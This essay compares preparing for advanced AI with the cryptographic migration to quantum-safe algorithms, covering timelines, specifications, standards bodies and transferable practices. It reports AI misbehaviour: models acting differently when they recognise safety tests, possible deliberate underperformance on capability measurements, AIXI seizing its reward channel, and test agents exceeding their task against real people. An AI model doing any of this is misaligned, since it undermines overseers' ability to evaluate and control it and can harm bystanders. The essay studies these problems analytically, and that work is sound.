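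The most detailed comparison is Arbital's *AI safety mindset*, an entry on a reference site about AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. A bridge builder has to find one design that stands up, but a cryptographer needs a design that survives every attack an opponent can think of. *AI safety mindset* recommends applying the cryptographer's harsher standard to AI by presuming that a new safety scheme fails, showing it to outsiders, and keeping it simple enough to analyse mathematically. It also notes that the comparison is limited because an AI that works as intended, unlike a codebreaker, is not an adversary.

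A commenter on the entry accepted that designers should expect a powerful optimiser to find extreme solutions, but thought it much more speculative to assume that ordinary training may produce a hostile superintelligence. Other critics add that training is a mathematical process with no intent to outwit anybody. Defenders reply that the trained system might try to. On either view, cryptographers' habits are clearly useful for defending against people who misuse AI. Whether they are also useful for choosing a training method depends on how often training produces hostile systems, which the comparison can't settle.

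Two brief remarks mention quantum computing. In a forum comment, Kinyanjui proposed adding an NSA quantum computing engineer to an existing analogy between alignment and cryptography, because a whole security system may rest on an assumption that nobody has examined. The security engineer Muffett (2025) joked that one reason he isn't worried about artificial general intelligence (AGI) is that he is still waiting for quantum computers to end the world. Delay is weak evidence that a danger is imaginary, but he is right that audiences tire of repeated warnings.

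Other papers connect the two fields without comparing them. *Implications of Quantum Computing for Artificial Intelligence alignment research* (2019) expected quantum computers not to matter for the technical alignment research of the time. *Quantum computing and artificial intelligence* (2025) argues that AI brings quantum code-breaking closer by improving compilation, error correction and calibration. If so, faster progress in AI would also mean an earlier CRQC.

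### What the two problems share

In both cases the date is uncertain, the preparation takes years, and some of the harm is permanent. Nobody can make recorded traffic secret again, and a company that has published a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can't recall every copy.

The most important similarity is that delay can do harm long before anyone knows when the technology will arrive. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that some measures, such as agreements to share power and reforms of slow institutions, are feasible only if people work on them before superintelligence arrives. Countries may agree to share power while none of them knows who will have it, but a country that already had it would have less reason to sign. *Preparing despite uncertainty* argues that even people who expect AGI much later have reason to prepare, because present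 and near-future systems will already affect government, the economy and security.

### X, Y and Z for a power network

Suppose the operator of a regional power network wants to protect it from attackers who use AI agents to break in. Replacing old controllers and separating them from the office computers will take six years, so Y is 6. X matters little here because the operator mainly needs to keep the power on rather than keep data secret. It applies only to information an attacker could copy now and use later, such as network plans.

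Z is a bigger problem. A CRQC either can or can't break a 2,048-bit RSA key, but AI makes attacks on a power network gradually easier, so there is no single date to put into Mosca's inequality. The operator can instead estimate the risk for each year. As an invented example, say an unprotected network has a 1% chance of a serious break-in this year, and the chance doubles annually. If protecting the network takes six years, the chance of at least one break-in before the work is finished is 51%. If it takes three years, the chance is 7%. If it takes six years but the operator closes the riskiest remote connections in the first year, halving the risk from then on, the chance is 29%.

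This calculation still shows Mosca's main lesson, that slow migration is dangerous, but does not require an arrival date. It also gives the operator a reason to do the most useful work first.

| Term | Recorded web traffic | Power network | Advanced AI in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Years the data must stay secret | Almost no meaning | No clear equivalent |
| Y | Years to install ML-KEM | Years to replace weak equipment | Unknown, because nobody has agreed on what to build |
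| Z | Years until a CRQC | A risk that rises each year | Depends partly on developers' own decisions |

For advanced AI in general, Y, the time needed to prepare, includes solving a research problem, and past migrations are no guide to how long that takes. Z, the time until the technology arrives, is partly a choice. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) comes close to Mosca's reasoning when it argues that delaying superintelligence would give people more time to work on alignment. But it adds that superintelligence could reduce other risks, such as those from synthetic biology, so delay helps only if the danger from AI is large compared with the others. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares development to risky surgery for a disease that would otherwise kill the patient. It finds that, for people alive now, the best course under many assumptions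 is to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly.

A bank can't choose when somebody builds a CRQC, but an AI company has some control over how fast it develops AI. In September 2026, OpenAI said it didn't believe the industry had solved its problems well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing*). But if one company slows down and its rivals don't, Z may change very little.

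### What exactly would fail?

Schneier's *Cryptography after the Aliens Land* (2018) supposes that aliens have developed quantum computing to its full potential, and concludes that even this would not end cryptography. Shor's algorithm threatens only cryptography that relies on particular mathematical problems, so an engineer can list the parts of a system that need replacing and leave the rest alone.

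Nobody can write such a list for superintelligence. Nielsen, in *ASI existential risk*, argues that experts disagree partly because they are confused about what the danger is. Many think of an AI that escapes control, find this implausible, and dismiss the whole risk. Nielsen thinks the more basic danger is the power such systems would give their users. The two dangers need different remedies, since an AI that always obeyed its owner would not escape control but would still help an owner who wanted to commit murder.

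Nielsen (2024) notes that sceptics often ask for a detailed scenario, but a superintelligence would by definition find methods that people can't foresee. This is a fair reply, though it makes the claim that AI is dangerous very hard to test. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that the best-known recent book on the danger, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, relies on vague theory illustrated with parables and analogies. The three have a stake in the answer, because critics accuse them of doing work that will destroy the world. An analogy with cryptography can't establish that the danger from AI is real, and can only suggest what to do if it is.

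The gap is narrower for specific threats. A power network's operator, for example, can say quite precisely which computers an intruder must not reach. Cryptographers also had an incomplete picture of the danger they faced, since most planners overlooked the kind of classical attack that AI models probably found in 2026. But engineers still knew which keys to replace and had larger ones available.

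### A cipher can be specified

Anyone can implement ML-KEM from NIST's published standard, and cryptographers largely agree on what would count as breaking it. The same openness and agreement allowed strangers to attack the candidates in NIST's contest and settle most disputes with a working program. There is no accepted specification of an aligned AI system to attack. A participant in the forum discussion *Seeking paid case studies on standards* saw no consensus even on how to remedy the more serious risks.

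AI research has at least one break that cryptographers would recognise. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined AIXI, an idealised agent that chooses whatever actions maximise a number arriving on its reward channel. Hutter imagined that people would control the number and so train the agent to be useful. His student Nick Hay pointed out that AIXI would get a higher total by seizing the channel from them. Arbital presents this example as valuable because the definition was exact, so nobody could avoid the conclusion by claiming to have meant something else. However, no computer can run AIXI. The goals of a real model are spread across billions of learned numbers, and there is no formula that a critic could refute.

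Defenders of the parallel can reply that the hardness of lattice problems is unproved too, and that a precise specification can leave out something important, as the KyberSlash timing flaw showed. Arbital gives a similar example. A builder proves that a program can respond to a password attempt only with "Yep" or "Nope", but an attacker works out the password from how long each "Nope" takes.

These replies show that cryptographic security is also a matter of judgement. The difference remains, though, because cryptographers can at least state the claim they can't prove. AI researchers can do that for smaller claims, such as "This monitor catches 99% of an agent's attempts to hide a back door in code", which is specific enough for others to try to disprove.

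### Models that recognise tests

ML-KEM does the same calculation in a laboratory as in a browser, but an AI model may behave differently if its input looks like a test. That possibility makes test results, the main evidence about the model's safety, less reliable.

In November 2026, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested two of Anthropic's Claude models on a task designed to tempt them into taking a forbidden shortcut. Fable 5.2 took it in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when peralice added a line to the start of the prompt saying that the task belonged to a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%. The experiment was a few days' work on one task, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

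*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a study from OpenAI, compared six models in safety tests and in comparable real use. In the tests, an agent working on a long task met a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and had to decide what to do. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured changed the results substantially. A false description moved the results in the opposite direction from a true one.

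The two findings may be compatible, because peralice's added line also gave a clue to what the benchmark was measuring. A version that mentioned a benchmark but not behaviour would help to separate the two effects.

Hsu and Arnesen also found that all six models did worse in the tests than in real use, so test results don't always make a model look better than it is. A regulator could allow for an error that always went one way, but can't easily correct for one whose direction depends on the model's guess about the test.

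Chinese models have this problem too. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported that they had gone from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the level of American models within months. In one case, DeepSeek's V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was probably fictional.

Researchers can make tests harder to recognise. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* takes real conversations with identifying details removed, keeps the beginning of each, and has a new model continue from there, so the input looks like ordinary use. This should help most with chat. The method is harder to apply to an agent that sends emails and changes files, because the test must also imitate everything the agent can access. Outsiders usually can't repeat such work because, as OpenAI acknowledges, privacy generally prevents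 companies from sharing users' conversations.

### No NIST, and nothing to install

NIST could convene a worldwide contest because governments and companies already routinely adopted its algorithms. Its work on AI is different. *NIST's Software Un-Standards* (Choi, 2025) covers both data encryption and AI in its history of NIST's computing standards, and discusses NIST's software work under the heading "self-governance frameworks". Such a framework lists what a company should consider, whereas FIPS 203 specifies exactly which bytes to send. Mueller and Yoo (2025) are more hopeful about AI standards, which they think could support effective governance if the institutions are well designed and governments help.

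NIST never had complete authority, but letting anyone attack the candidate algorithms helped it regain some trust after Dual_EC_DRBG. An AI institute could earn trust this way only if it had something comparable for outsiders to attack.

ML-KEM also fitted into the existing key-exchange step in TLS. A business that reaches an AI model over the internet can also often switch to another by changing a few lines of code, but there is no model that experts agree is safe enough to switch to. In his second dialogue, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, Yudkowsky distinguishes designers who can look up established practice from those whose system is so new that they must invent their own. An engineer who installs ML-KEM can follow established practice, while an AI company must mostly invent its own.

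### AI researchers can study the real thing

Researchers preparing for advanced AI have one large advantage over cryptanalysts, because they can experiment on capable models every day. Cryptanalysts can't run a large quantum attack on a lattice-based scheme, since the machine doesn't exist. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) says that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment tests, and that researchers can still study the problem directly in current models.

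Such findings can go out of date quickly. Only four days before the Fable 5.2 result, peralice published evidence that models often keep cheating even when a test is obvious. Kyber, by contrast, hardly changed between 2022 and its standardisation, so what a year of attacks showed about it still applied at the end of that year. Nobody knows how much researchers can learn about a much more capable model by studying today's, and a system that recognises every test would be the hardest to study.

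Experiments on AI can also hurt people, unlike laboratory attacks on a cipher. In August 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that agents in a cybersecurity test had gone beyond their assigned task and taken sustained action against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the agents had internet access so that they would have the same tools as a real attacker. The institute paused its riskiest tests until it had tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered the design of the tests.

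### Which practices might transfer?

**Open attack contests** would work best on narrow defences, such as the monitor that looks for back doors in code. The organisers would have to define a successful attack in advance, keep the monitor unchanged for months, and give outsiders enough access to study it. Given what happened at AISI, they would also need a sealed environment. Attackers would need permission to publish what they find. *AI Governance Is Repeating Cybersecurity's Mistakes* says that software companies once insisted that only they should decide when to reveal flaws in their products, and that the dispute took most of a decade to resolve.

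**Hedging** requires defences that fail for different reasons, like the two halves of a hybrid key exchange. Suppose two AI monitors each miss 10 of every 100 harmful actions. If their misses are unrelated, about one action will get past both. If the monitors come from similar models and share eight of their misses, the second will catch only two of the ten that the first misses. Buyers would therefore need to test the monitors together. MIRI makes the same point about hiding seven keys on one computer, since a thief who can find two of them has probably found a way to get them all.

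**Agility** would mean being able to withdraw a model quickly after somebody finds a serious fault in it. Switching models may be easy, but a company must first know where it uses the model and which accounts and machines the model can control. The company also needs a tested fallback, which would have to be ordinary software or people if every available model had the same fault.

**Dated deadlines** work when people know how to do the task. Britain has told organisations to finish identifying their cryptography by 2028, and a government could likewise require operators of power networks to list every AI agent with access to their controls by a certain date. People don't yet know how to solve alignment, so reaching a deadline for it would show only how long they had tried. A limit based on what a system can do makes more sense for alignment than a date, as in Yudkowsky's proposal to suspend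 a system that has improved by more than a set amount. But this requires measuring the improvement, and a model that detects the test might deliberately do badly.
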